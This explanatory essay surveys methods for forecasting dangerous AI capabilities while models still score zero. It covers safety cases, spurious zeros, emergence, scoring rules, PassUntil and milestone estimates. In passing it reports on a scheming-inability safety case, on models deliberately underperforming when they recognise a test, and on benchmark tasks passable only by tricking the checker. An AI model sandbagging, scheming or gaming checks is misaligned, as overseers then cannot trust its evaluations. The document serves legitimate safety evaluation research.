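# Forecasting dangerous AI capabilities that current models score zero on

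## What a score of zero does and does not show

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would let it, or a person using it, cause serious harm, such as breaking into a power company's network or helping a novice make a biological weapon. Evaluators can't test the harm itself, so they use proxy tasks, which are harmless exercises that require the same skills. In computer security, the usual proxy is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must find a string of characters hidden in a target system. Scores on the hardest tasks can stay at or near zero and then rise steeply. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that Irregular, a company that tests the security skills of AI models, saw the success rate on its hard tasks rise from near zero to roughly 60%. Forecasting such a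 rise while the score is still zero is difficult, partly because a zero can have several different causes.

Developers have used low scores to justify releasing their models. The formal version of this reasoning is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Safety cases are already used in the nuclear and aviation industries. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) said that AI developers were relying largely on inability arguments, which claim that a system could not do the harmful thing even without safeguards. Lawrence Chan of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, said much the same about informal practice in Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*.

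In the template Goemans and colleagues propose, the developer starts from a risk model, for example that an AI system helps someone without technical expertise find weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer turns this risk model into suites of capture-the-flag tasks, sets a threshold at the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, and argues that the risk is acceptable if the AI system scores below it. *Safety Cases* (2024) is stricter and requires the model to still fail after developers fine-tune it (train it further) on the proxy tasks themselves, and to keep failing through any changes during deployment.

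Google DeepMind has built a case of this kind for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the company argued that a model covertly pursuing its own aims could do severe harm only if it had both situational awareness (a grasp of its own circumstances) and stealth at the level of the best humans. It then used results on proxy tasks to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that inability arguments would come first but would stop holding as systems improved and eventually crossed the thresholds. A forecaster has to estimate when that will happen.

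*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) identifies two premises that these safety cases often rely on. One is that a model that does not show a capability in testing probably cannot use it to cause harm. The other is that evaluators will see simpler precursor capabilities before a model gains the dangerous one.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that evaluators cannot at present justify treating a failed test as proof that a model lacks a capability, or relying on precursors to warn of a dangerous one. A success proves that a model can do at least that much, but a failure does not prove that it can do no more, because better tools or further training may turn the failure into a success. A precursor may appear too late to serve as a warning, either because the danger follows before the next test or because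 a common cause produces both at once. It may also not be a prerequisite at all, since a model might reach the dangerous capability by another route. These objections are sound, but they rule out only certainty and do not show how often a warning would in fact have come in time.

### Why a test returns zero

Every test has a floor, the lowest score it can show. The floor is zero for an open-ended task and 25%, the rate of guessing, for a multiple-choice test with four options. A model that is far from being able to do a task can get the same floor score as one that is close to succeeding.

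A model that scores zero may lack the ability, as an inability argument requires, or it may have had too few attempts. Nguyen (2026), in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, tested a coding agent built on Gemma 4 E4B, a small language model, on 128 tasks taken from real software projects. The agent failed 83 of them in all eight of its runs. Two altered versions then made eight further runs at each of the 83 and solved 7 at least once. Nguyen does not attribute these successes to the alterations. An agent that solves a task once in ten runs on average has a 43% chance (0.9 to the power 8) of failing eight times in a row, so luck alone would produce a few late successes.

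Most of the zeros in the same record were not near misses of this sort. The altered agents attempted the 83 tasks in 664 runs and succeeded in 10. If they had had a one-in-ten chance of solving each task on each run, they would probably have succeeded in about 66. Seventy-six tasks stayed unsolved in all sixteen runs.

Rarer successes are easier to miss. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had turned weaknesses in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. If the success rate were one in a hundred, an evaluator who stopped after eight attempts would record a zero 92% of the time. A run of failures can put an upper limit on the success rate, but after eight attempts that limit is still high. In a rerun of the experiment, the newer Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times.

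All-or-nothing scoring is another source of zeros. Goemans and colleagues favour capture-the-flag tasks partly because they are easy to grade, since the model either has the flag or does not. But an agent that gets through most of the exercise without capturing the flag scores zero, the same as one that never gets started.

A score also depends on elicitation, the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and computing budget that evaluators use to bring out a model's best performance. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of GPT-4 Turbo on CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws. The model at first exploited only 5% of the flaws of one common type. When another team gave it a better scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and act in steps, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several.

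A model may also score zero because it was allowed too few tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. AISI found that models solved about 8% of its cyber tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran up to twelve models on seven benchmarks with budgets far above the usual ones. Newer models generally reached higher scores at the large budgets. An evaluator who keeps the budget fixed may therefore understate each new generation's ability by more than the last, and a series of zeros may hide real progress. It is less clear how far this holds outside computer security. McFadyen and colleagues found that the gains varied sharply between benchmarks, and AISI notes that METR's results suggest weaker gains on some software tasks.

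Models sometimes score zero because the task is faulty. In *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026) audited the production record of Terminal-Bench 3, a benchmark of technical work at a computer's command line. They found 125 tasks that no agent had honestly passed. In 14 of these, the task author's own reference solution failed. In 8, the computing environment caused at least half of the failures, and 4 could be passed only by tricking the automatic checker. Another 21 had too little evidence in the record to show that anyone could solve them. They accepted the remaining 78 as unsolved tasks with a working solution, but for 53 of those the evidence was a single successful run of the reference solution.

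Two of the 125 tasks show that agents can score zero for very different reasons. On one, agents made 33 attempts and wrote a median of about 275,000 tokens per failed attempt, although the reference solution worked. On the other, all 18 attempts ended in an infrastructure failure before the agent had done any substantive work.

Anthropic argues in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) that if a leading model fails a task in all of 100 attempts, the most likely explanation is a faulty task. The Terminal-Bench audit does not support this, since it positively identified a defect in only 26 of 125 cases. The kind of task may explain the difference, because contributors to Terminal-Bench set out to write problems that models would fail, whereas Anthropic was advising teams that build everyday products. Graders also make mistakes on individual attempts. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use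 Agents* (2026) puts the share of wrong "fail" verdicts at 15.3% across five benchmarks. One of the tasks asked for a battery reading on a machine that had no battery data. None of these figures comes from dangerous-capability tests, so the share of spurious zeros in those tests is unknown.

Even on a sound task, a model can fail at a step unrelated to the capability being tested. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues note that agents may spend most of an attempt installing software or untangling dependencies and never reach the intended problem. If this happens on a test of exploit-writing, the score reflects the model's skill at installing software instead.

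Faulty tasks and irrelevant obstacles especially distort forecasts. They keep the score at zero however capable models become, and when someone fixes them, the score can jump without a new model. Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, rose from 42% to 95% after Anthropic's staff fixed grading errors and gave the model a less restrictive scaffold. On a chart of scores over time, that would look like a sudden gain in ability.

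A model that recognises a test may also underperform on purpose, so *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls for evaluations that still work when a model does this.

### Why the zeros can end abruptly

Even if evaluators have ruled out all of this and the zeros are genuine, larger models may start to score well with little warning. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. For example, GPT-3's score on a test of simple arithmetic stayed close to zero in versions with fewer than 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), then rose sharply at that size.

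One instructive case is Word in Context, a test of understanding what a word means in a particular sentence. With a single example to learn from, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance. Its developers, who knew the model best, suspected that the problem was its architecture and training objective and that scaling up might not fix it. They proposed building a different kind of model. Their reasoning was plausible but wrong, since Google's PaLM later beat chance with about eight times the training compute and no such redesign.

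For long tasks, simple arithmetic can turn a gradual improvement into a jump. If a task has *k* steps, the model passes each with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, then the probability of completing the whole task is *p* to the power *k*. Take *k* = 32, the number of steps in AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network:

| Chance of passing each step | Chance of completing all 32 | Chance of at least one success in ten attempts |
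|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 3.4% | 29% |
| 95% | 19% | 88% |
| 98% | 52% | over 99% |

Raising the success rate on each step from 80% to 90% multiplies the overall success rate by 43, but an evaluator who makes ten attempts will probably see only failures at either level. At 95%, the evaluator will probably see at least one success. The underlying skill did not improve abruptly, and anyone who could measure *p* directly would have seen it rise throughout.

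The formula can underestimate or overestimate an agent's chances on a real task. An agent can notice a mistake and go back, which raises its chances above *p* to the power *k*. It can also carry an early mistake into later steps, which lowers them. Anthropic warns that errors in long agent runs spread and compound.

Steps differ in difficulty too. If a model always passes 31 of a task's 32 steps and never passes the other, its average pass rate is 97%, and the formula gives a predicted success rate of 36%. The actual success rate is zero and will stay zero until the model can do that step.

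Attempts can also differ, perhaps because some begin with a good plan and others with a bad one. If the agent passes each step 99% of the time in half of the attempts and 81% of the time in the other half, the average is 90%. The table gives a success rate of 3.4% for that average, but the actual rate is about 36%, nearly all from the better half. So the average pass rate per step is a poor basis for forecasting unless the evaluator also knows how failures cluster.

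Compounding across separately scored steps cannot fully explain sudden rises, because Wei and colleagues observed them on classification tests, where the model gives one short answer rather than completing a series of actions.

### What a forecast has to state

The onset of a capability is the first model, training step or date at which the success rate rises above a stated level. The definition has to include that level, because a forecaster who leaves it open can claim to have been right under either a lenient or a strict standard. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached the onset of Firefox exploitation if a single success counts, but it was far short of it if the standard is success in half of all attempts.

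Lead time is how far ahead of a capability's onset a method gives its warning, measured in training compute, training steps, model generations or months. Whether it is long enough depends on how often evaluators test and how long precautions take to put in place. A lead time in one unit does not convert reliably into another. Barnett and Thiergart point out that better algorithms, or improvements made after training, can produce a dangerous capability without more training compute, so a warning that seemed early enough in compute may leave too few months to prepare.

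A false alarm is a warning for a capability that does not then arrive. Under the standard procedure that Barnett and Thiergart describe, a developer that sees a precursor stops development or deployment until it has taken sufficient precautions, so a false alarm delays its work. Counting false alarms requires a deadline for the capability to arrive. For example, a warning based on GPT-3's results that models would soon master Word in Context would have looked mistaken until PaLM came out.

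A forecast needs all three because any one is easy to satisfy at the expense of the others. A method that warns about every capability for every model will never miss an onset and will give long lead times, but nobody could act on its warnings. A method that waits for the first success will raise few false alarms but give hardly any notice.

Researchers have tried five ways of getting a useful warning from a model that still scores zero. Some think the scoring rule hides steady progress that a finer measure, such as the probability the model assigns to the right answer, will reveal. Others divide a long task into milestones and test the model on each part. A third group borrows from educational testing, using easier tasks of known difficulty to estimate how far the model still has to go. More cautious researchers treat a zero only as evidence for an upper bound on the success rate, and try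 to work out how low that bound is. Others test what the model can do after some fine-tuning, or look for signals inside the network.

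## The view that the scoring rule hides steady progress

A model's test score depends on both its answers and the rule used to mark them. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the scoring rule produced many of the sudden jumps other researchers had reported. On their account, larger models get steadily better at choosing each token, but a rule that gives no credit unless every token is right produces a long run of zeros and then a steep rise. If so, a forecaster could predict the rise by giving the same models partial credit.

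### How smooth improvement becomes a jump

The argument starts from scaling laws, which describe how a language model's loss falls as its developers add parameters, data or compute. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. For a single token, it equals −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The loss is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* shrinks.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo suppose that a model with *N* parameters has a loss per token of (*N*/*c*)^α, where *c* is positive and α is negative, so that the loss falls smoothly as the model grows. Turning the loss back into a probability gives

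*p* = exp(−(*N*/*c*)^α).

If a model gets each token right with probability *p* and its errors are independent, it gets all *L* tokens of an answer right with probability *p* to the power *L*, as with the steps of a long task. The expected number of wrong tokens is *L*(1 − *p*), which changes only in proportion to the per-token error rate.

Suppose, for example, that the answer has ten tokens and that every tenfold increase in parameters halves the loss:

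| Parameters | Loss per token | Chance that one token is right | Expected wrong tokens | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1.6 | 20% | 8.0 | 0.00001% |
| 1 billion | 0.8 | 45% | 5.5 | 0.03% |
| 10 billion | 0.4 | 67% | 3.3 | 1.8% |
| 100 billion | 0.2 | 82% | 1.8 | 14% |
| 1 trillion | 0.1 | 90% | 1.0 | 37% |

An evaluator with 200 questions would probably record zeros for the two smallest models and then scores of around 2%, 14% and 37%. Counting wrong tokens would show steady improvement from the first model to the last.

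The all-or-nothing scores also follow a regular pattern, if the evaluator can measure them finely enough. Minus the natural logarithm of the chance of a fully correct answer is 16 for the smallest model and halves with each larger model, to 8, 4, 2 and 1. A forecaster who knew the first two numbers could work out the other three. In principle, then, evaluators can forecast the all-or-nothing score without replacing it, but in this example they would have to measure the smallest model's success rate, which is about one in nine million.

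Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo concede that token errors are not really independent, but they find that assuming independence reproduces the shape of the published curves. They also attribute part of the apparent jump in performance to limited data. Some tests had too few questions to detect a low success rate, and researchers had tested too few large models to show how the curve rose.

### Re-scoring the reported jumps

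Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo first tried this on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, using four models from the GPT-3 family with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. When only a fully correct answer counted, the ability to produce answers of four or five digits seemed to appear suddenly. They then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. On that measure, the models improved smoothly with size.

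They also generated more questions and kept the original scoring rule. With the larger test, even the smallest model did better than chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts. This is the more useful of the two results for a forecaster because it concerns the score that people had found unpredictable.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" measured how suddenly scores rose on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks. For each combination of task, scoring rule and model family, it divided the gap between the best and worst scores by the typical change in score from one model size to the next. A high ratio suggests that most of the improvement came in one jump. High ratios appeared under at most 5 of the 39 scoring rules. In a separate list of jumps that a researcher had identified by hand, more than 92%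 occurred under either exact string match or a multiple-choice mark that is 1 if the model gives its highest probability to the right option and 0 otherwise. That percentage is limited evidence unless we know how often BIG-Bench's tasks used each rule, because a widely used rule would account for more jumps even if it didn't cause them.

Unlike compounding errors, multiple-choice scoring could explain the jumps that Wei and colleagues saw on classification tests. The mark on a question changes from 0 to 1 when the model gives the right option a higher probability than any other, even if that probability has been rising gradually. This explains a jump on one question, but the average over a whole test would jump only if the marks on many questions changed at about the same model size.

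Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo deliberately produced sudden jumps in measured ability in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of such jumps. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the number of photographs with an error below a chosen cut-off rose suddenly. Transformers that classified handwritten characters also seemed to acquire the skill abruptly when they got credit only for classifying every character in a sequence correctly. These experiments show that a scoring rule can create a jump, but not that one created any particular jump in a language model. Schaeffer and his colleagues explicitly leave open whether language models can have emergent abilities.

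The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic, because a model that adds 4237 and 5487 and answers 2724 instead of 9724 is only one edit away from the correct answer but wrong by 7,000. The survey also lists tasks that still show discontinuities after a change of metric, including modular arithmetic and French–English translation, and criticizes the 2023 paper for matching its model to the data by eye, without error bounds. The arithmetic example may matter little to a forecaster, because a score that measures the size of errors badly can still be a good predictor of when models will answer correctly.

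Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) raise an objection that is harder to answer in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They regard large sudden jumps as rare and think that measurement may explain many of them. But they point out that the all-or-nothing measure is often the one that matters, and that it isn't clear anyone can predict it from a smoother one. For example, an exploit with one wrong character does not get an attacker in. They also suspect hindsight, since researchers may choose the smooth measure only after seeing the jump. The edit-distance result is open to this criticism because it came from re-scoring models whose success or failure was already known. A real forecast would have to fix the measure beforehand and then predict the success rate of an untested model.

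### From likelihood to a multiple-choice mark

A likelihood score is the probability a model assigns to the correct answer, whether or not it produces that answer. The evaluator reads it directly from the model's output, so it is almost never exactly zero, and it changes even when every answer is wrong. Several scores start from this quantity. The following made-up example shows how they can come apart for a question with four options, of which A is correct:

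| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of writing A | 2% | 4% |
| Probability of writing B, C, D | 1%, 0.5%, 0.5% | 6%, 1%, 1% |
| Log-probability of A | −3.9 | −3.2 |
| A's share among the four options | 50% | 33% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| Multiple-choice mark | 1 | 0 |

The probabilities in the first two rows add up to much less than 100% because the model could also write something that is not one of the options. The log-probability uses only the first row. A's share is its probability divided by the total probability of the four options. The Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between each option's share and its ideal value (1 for A, 0 for the others). The mark depends only on which option has the largest share.

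The larger model does better on log-probability because it is twice as likely to write the right answer. It still gets the question wrong because one of the wrong options became six times as likely. A forecaster who tracked only the probability of the right answer would have expected progress.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) found that the scoring rule often obscures the link between training compute and performance in real models. The study tested five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and measured how closely each score tracked training compute on each question. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of questions, compared with only about 40% for the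 right answer's share of the probability given to the listed options. Using the Brier score instead of that share made little difference, but marking each answer right or wrong weakened the correlation further. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

Most of the damage to forecasts comes from the wrong options, before anyone applies an all-or-nothing scoring rule. The probabilities of these options also tend to rise with compute, but by widely varying amounts. If a model gives 40% to the right answer and 20% to each of three wrong ones, it answers correctly. If it gives the remaining 60% to a single wrong one, it answers incorrectly. Averaging over many questions does not remove the problem, because the result on each question depends on whether any single wrong option is more probable than the right one.

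"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (2023) offered the Brier score as a smooth replacement for the multiple-choice mark. In 2024 its three authors, writing with Schoelkopf and others, corrected this. They found that the Brier score does not restore the predictability lost when the wrong options enter the calculation. They suggest also forecasting the probability of every wrong option on every question, but leave open whether this would work, since the probability of the wrong options can vary by several orders of magnitude for a given probability of the right answer.

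### Tests that stay at chance under every score

On some tests, smoother scores show no progress beyond guessing until just before the ordinary score starts to rise. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested them about every 43 billion tokens. They compared each result with the pre-training loss, the model's average error in predicting the general text it was learning from. On eight of the twelve tests, performance improved steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which were exam questions and school mathematics problems, each in English and Chinese, all three models performed at chance level until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve.

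For the two sets of exam questions, Du and colleagues replaced accuracy with the probability of the right answer and then with the Brier score, and the threshold remained under both. The Brier score, for which lower is better, did improve before the threshold, but they show why this was not progress. Suppose that, regardless of the question, one model puts all its probability on option A and another gives each of the four options 25%. The first gets a Brier score of 0 on a quarter of the questions and 2 on the rest, an average of 1.5, while the second gets 0.75. A model can therefore halve its score just by becoming less confident, and only a score below 0.75 means that it has learned something.

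The 2023 paper reported that jumps in Google's LaMDA models disappeared under the Brier score on four BIG-Bench tasks. Du and colleagues think it overlooked how those scores compare with guessing. They infer from the published values that the scores had been divided by the number of options. If so, only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing on those tasks, which looks like a jump.

This evidence is good for the exam questions but weaker for the mathematics problems, for which no continuous score was reported. The English mathematics test had 1,319 problems, so a model with a success rate of one in ten thousand would most likely have scored zero, and the test would probably have missed a slow rise to that rate from one in a million.

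A threshold in the loss could still be useful for forecasting, because developers can predict the loss itself quite well. Du and colleagues write the loss of a model with *N* parameters, for a fixed amount of data, as *L*∞ + (*N*₀/*N*)^α, where *L*∞ is the part that no model can remove and α is now positive. If an ability appears when the loss falls below η, it appears at

*N* = *N*₀ (η − *L*∞)^(−1/α).

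However, the forecaster needs to know η, which cannot be estimated from the flat part of the curve. Du and colleagues found that η was about 2.2 by training models until their loss fell below it. The figure does not apply directly to another developer's models, because the loss depends on the training text and on how the developer splits it into tokens. All four tests had about the same threshold, so improvement on one could not have given early warning of improvement on the others.

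More recent experiments on small models also find abrupt changes in continuous measures. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that learned addition from different random starting points. Their results fell into two clusters, even when the score was the loss on the worst token of the answer, which has no all-or-nothing cut-off. Where this happens, even a perfect forecast can give only the probability that a particular training run will end up in the better cluster. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, jumped together. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not all of them. That seems the fairest reading of the evidence, and it means that a forecaster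 who sees a flat line cannot tell whether the metric is hiding progress.

### Measuring very small success rates

An evaluator can also keep the scoring rule and measure much smaller success rates. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses a method called PassUntil, which samples answers to each question until *r* of them have passed, where *r* is 1 or 2. If this takes *K* attempts, the estimated pass rate is *r*/*K*. With *r* = 1, a model that first succeeds on its 20,000th attempt gets an estimate of 0.005%, whereas an ordinary test would almost certainly have scored it zero. Hu and colleagues stop sampling at a limit such as 100,000 attempts.

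The estimate *r*/*K* is the pass rate that makes the observed result most likely, but it is noisy, and when *r* is 1 it is too high on average. If the true pass rate is 0.1%, for example, the estimates average about 0.7%, because an occasional early success produces a very large estimate.

Hu and colleagues forecast a larger model's pass rate by assuming that it follows exp(−*cN*^(−α)), the formula from the 2023 emergence paper with different constants. Plotting log(−log(pass rate)) against log *N* then gives a straight line, which they fit to small models and extend to the larger one.

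They trained two series of models with between 0.03 and 2.4 billion parameters, one on computer code and the other on code and general text. They used the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters to forecast the pass rate of the largest. The tests were HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems; Date Understanding, which asks questions about dates; and Emoji Movie, in which the model names a film from a row of emoji. They tried fitting one curve to a whole test and a separate curve to each question.

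| Test | Actual pass rate | Forecast from one curve | Forecast from a curve per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.99% | 6.55% (9% too high) | 5.99% (0.05% too low) |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.28% | 5.19% (21% too high) | 4.40% (3% too high) |
| Date Understanding, second series | 0.346% | 0.377% (9% too high) | 0.352% (2% too high) |
| Emoji Movie, second series | 0.261% | 0.238% (9% too low) | 0.311% (19% too high) |

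The paper's abstract quotes the best of these results, an error of 0.05%, but the other forecasts are still good. An error of 19% in a pass rate of 0.26% would hardly matter for a safety decision, and a model with that pass rate could easily score zero on an ordinary test of a few hundred questions.

The forecasts didn't extend far beyond the fitted models, though. The largest model had 1.6 times as many parameters as the largest one used in the fit, and about 2.6 times the training compute, since Hu and colleagues increased the training data in proportion. Every pass rate in the table is also below 6%, so the forecasts cover only the start of the rise. They don't show that the method can predict when a model will succeed in half of its attempts.

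Other tasks did not follow the straight line. Hu and colleagues tested eight tasks in which the model has to pick up an unusual pattern from a few examples. On five, the pass rate grew faster and faster compared with the line, so a forecast from the small models would have been too low and the warning too late. PassUntil can detect much lower pass rates than ordinary scoring, but on the other three tasks, one or two of the smallest models still did not pass once, even with 100,000 attempts per question.

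They suggest the acceleration happens because a model may contain several methods of solving a task. A method that hardly works in small models may improve quickly with size and become the main one. They fitted a curve that assumes two such methods to the data, but they describe this test as superficial.

Success on long tasks, by contrast, should rise more slowly than the straight-line law predicts. Hu and colleagues prove this for tasks in which the success rate on each step follows the law. The easy steps produce quick gains at first, but later the hardest step limits progress. A forecaster who extended a straight line from small models would then warn too early. That is safer than warning too late, but it could look like a false alarm.

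PassUntil has two practical limits for dangerous capabilities. It does not work where guessing can succeed, which rules out multiple-choice tests. Hu and colleagues had to remove films with names such as "It" from Emoji Movie because a model could guess them by chance. PassUntil also takes a lot of compute. A hundred thousand attempts at a short programming problem are feasible, but the same number of attempts at 10 million tokens each, the lower of the two token budgets in AISI's cyber tests, would use a trillion tokens on a single task.

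### The GPT-4 coding forecast

A forecast in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) had a far longer lead time. OpenAI predicted how well GPT-4 would do on HumanEval from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute, and it recorded the prediction before GPT-4's training had finished. The formula was

−(average of log pass rate) = α*C*^(−*k*),

where *C* is the training compute and α and *k* are positive constants. This is the sequence 16, 8, 4, 2, 1 once more, with compute in place of parameters and an average over many problems.

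OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. It published the graph for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. It says the forecasts for the other five were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

The forecast covered only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once, given a large number of attempts. The formula requires this, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity and a single unsolved problem would make the average meaningless. OpenAI supposes that the same law holds for harder problems but could not check. Shah and colleagues note that this restriction limits forecasts to tasks with a pass rate above zero today. Making many attempts allows more tasks to be included, since a model that succeeds once in 10,000 tries would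 score zero on an ordinary test but could still be used in the fit, though it does not help with tasks that the small models never solve.

An average of logarithms can also differ greatly from the average pass rate. If a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 0.1% of the time, its average pass rate is about 45%, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 3%. A forecaster who correctly predicts the 3% figure cannot work out from it the average pass rate or which problems the model will be able to solve.

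The same report contains a trend that would have misled a forecaster. On Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model can judge a bet by its odds rather than its outcome, larger models had been doing worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Shah and colleagues count this among the few jumps they found from chance to above 90%, and they estimate that the jump took about a tenfold increase in training compute. Hindsight Neglect came from a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse, so it is weak evidence of how common such reversals are.

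In these experiments, Hu and colleagues and OpenAI predicted how fast a success rate would rise on tasks that small models could already do occasionally. Neither forecast a dangerous capability, so the results give no estimate of how often the method would predict a capability that then failed to appear.

### The likelihood of a long solution

Sampling until the first success may be impractical when an agent scores zero on a long task. An alternative that uses less computation is to calculate how likely the model would be to produce a reference solution, a worked answer written by a person. The evaluator runs the solution through the model once and multiplies the probabilities of its tokens. Google DeepMind used a score of this kind in its 2024 dangerous-capability tests, as a last resort for tasks on which its other methods had produced no estimate.

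The result can be far below the true success rate, because a long task usually has many valid solutions. Suppose an agent always completes a programming task but picks each of six variable names at random from ten equally good options. It can write a million equivalent programs, each with a probability of at most one in a million. An evaluator who looked only at the reference program would conclude that the agent almost never succeeds. The same problem can arise even when the solution is one fixed string. Hu and colleagues point out that GPT-4 can write "123" as at least three different sequences of tokens.

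There is no reason to expect the gap to stay the same from one model to the next. If it did, it would matter less, because a forecaster could follow the trend and ignore the level. But a new model might become more capable and also develop its own way of working, so the likelihood it assigns to a human's solution could fall while its success rate rose.

The trend in log-likelihood can also overstate progress, because most tokens in a long solution are routine. Suppose a solution has 500 tokens, and a new model reduces the average loss on 499 of them from 0.20 to 0.15. The log-likelihood of the solution rises by about 25, a large apparent gain. But if the remaining token picks out the vulnerable function, and the model still gives it a probability of one in a million, the agent is hardly any closer to succeeding by that route. Looking only at the least likely token, as *Random Scaling of Emergent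 Capabilities* did for addition, may not help, because in a long solution that token may just be part of an odd file name.

Hu and colleagues used the reference solution more carefully. They took questions that their small models sometimes passed and measured how the pass rate varied with the loss on the reference solution. They then forecast the larger model's loss on questions that the small models had hardly ever passed, and used that relationship to convert the loss into a pass rate. They warn that the conversion is imprecise, since questions with the same loss can have different pass rates. It also requires easier questions that the model can pass and that are similar enough to the hard ones for the same conversion to apply.

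## The view that a long task can be measured by its parts

Google DeepMind tried two other methods before turning to the likelihood of a reference solution. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong et al., 2024) introduced both for agents that fail every complete run of a long task. In the milestone method, evaluators split the task into steps and test the agent on each separately. In expert best-of-N, a person guides the agent through the task, and evaluators measure how much guidance it needs.

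### The milestone method

Milestones are intermediate steps that the agent must complete in a fixed order. For each one, evaluators put the agent in a prepared state, in which someone has already done the earlier steps, and run it several times to see how often it completes the next. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, write the estimate for the whole task as

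P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁),

where P(M₂ | M₁) is the chance that an agent at the first milestone goes on to reach the second. Suppose a task requires the agent to rent a server, install a program on it and connect the program to another machine. If the agent passes these steps in 6, 3 and 1 of ten runs, the estimate is 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.1, or 1.8%. An agent with that success rate would fail 30 complete runs in a row 58% of the time.

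Phuong and colleagues used a Bayesian version of this calculation. According to *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026), Phuong's team ran the agent ten times at each milestone, assumed beforehand that all success rates between 0 and 1 were equally likely, and reported an upper limit that the overall success rate had a 97.5% chance of falling below. This method gives an upper limit even if the agent fails every run.

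The method's main advantage is that it tests the late steps as often as the early ones. If a task has four milestones and the agent passes each one it reaches 30% of the time, it completes the task in 0.81% of runs. Out of 100 runs from the start, about 30 reach the second step, 9 the third and fewer than 3 the fourth. The evaluator learns almost nothing about the last step and has a 44% chance of seeing no success at all. By starting the agent from prepared states, the evaluator can test every step 100 times.

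If *p* is the true success rate, an estimate from *N* complete runs has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*N*. With *N* runs at each milestone, the variance of the product is approximately

*p*² × [(1/*p*₁ − 1) + … + (1/*p*ₙ − 1)] / *N*.

In the example, the typical error falls from 0.90 to 0.25 percentage points, and the variance falls by a factor of about 13. Højmark and colleagues prove from this formula that splitting a task never increases the variance. The formula omits some small terms, but the result also holds with them included.

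Part of this gain depends on how much compute a failed run uses. A hundred runs at each of four equally long steps use as much compute as 100 runs of the whole task that all last to the end. If evaluators can stop a whole-task run at its first failure, the same compute is enough for about 280 of them, and milestones reduce the variance by a factor of only about 4.5.

### What engineers do differently

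Engineers use the same idea to estimate how often a building would fail in an earthquake. Zuev (2015) calculates in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* that estimating a failure probability of one in 10,000 to within about 10% takes a million direct simulations. Subset simulation, which Siu-Kui Au and James Beck devised, replaces the rare event with a series of more common ones. An engineer might estimate how often the roof moves more than 10 centimetres, then how often it moves more than 20 in the cases where it has moved more than 10, and so on up to failure.

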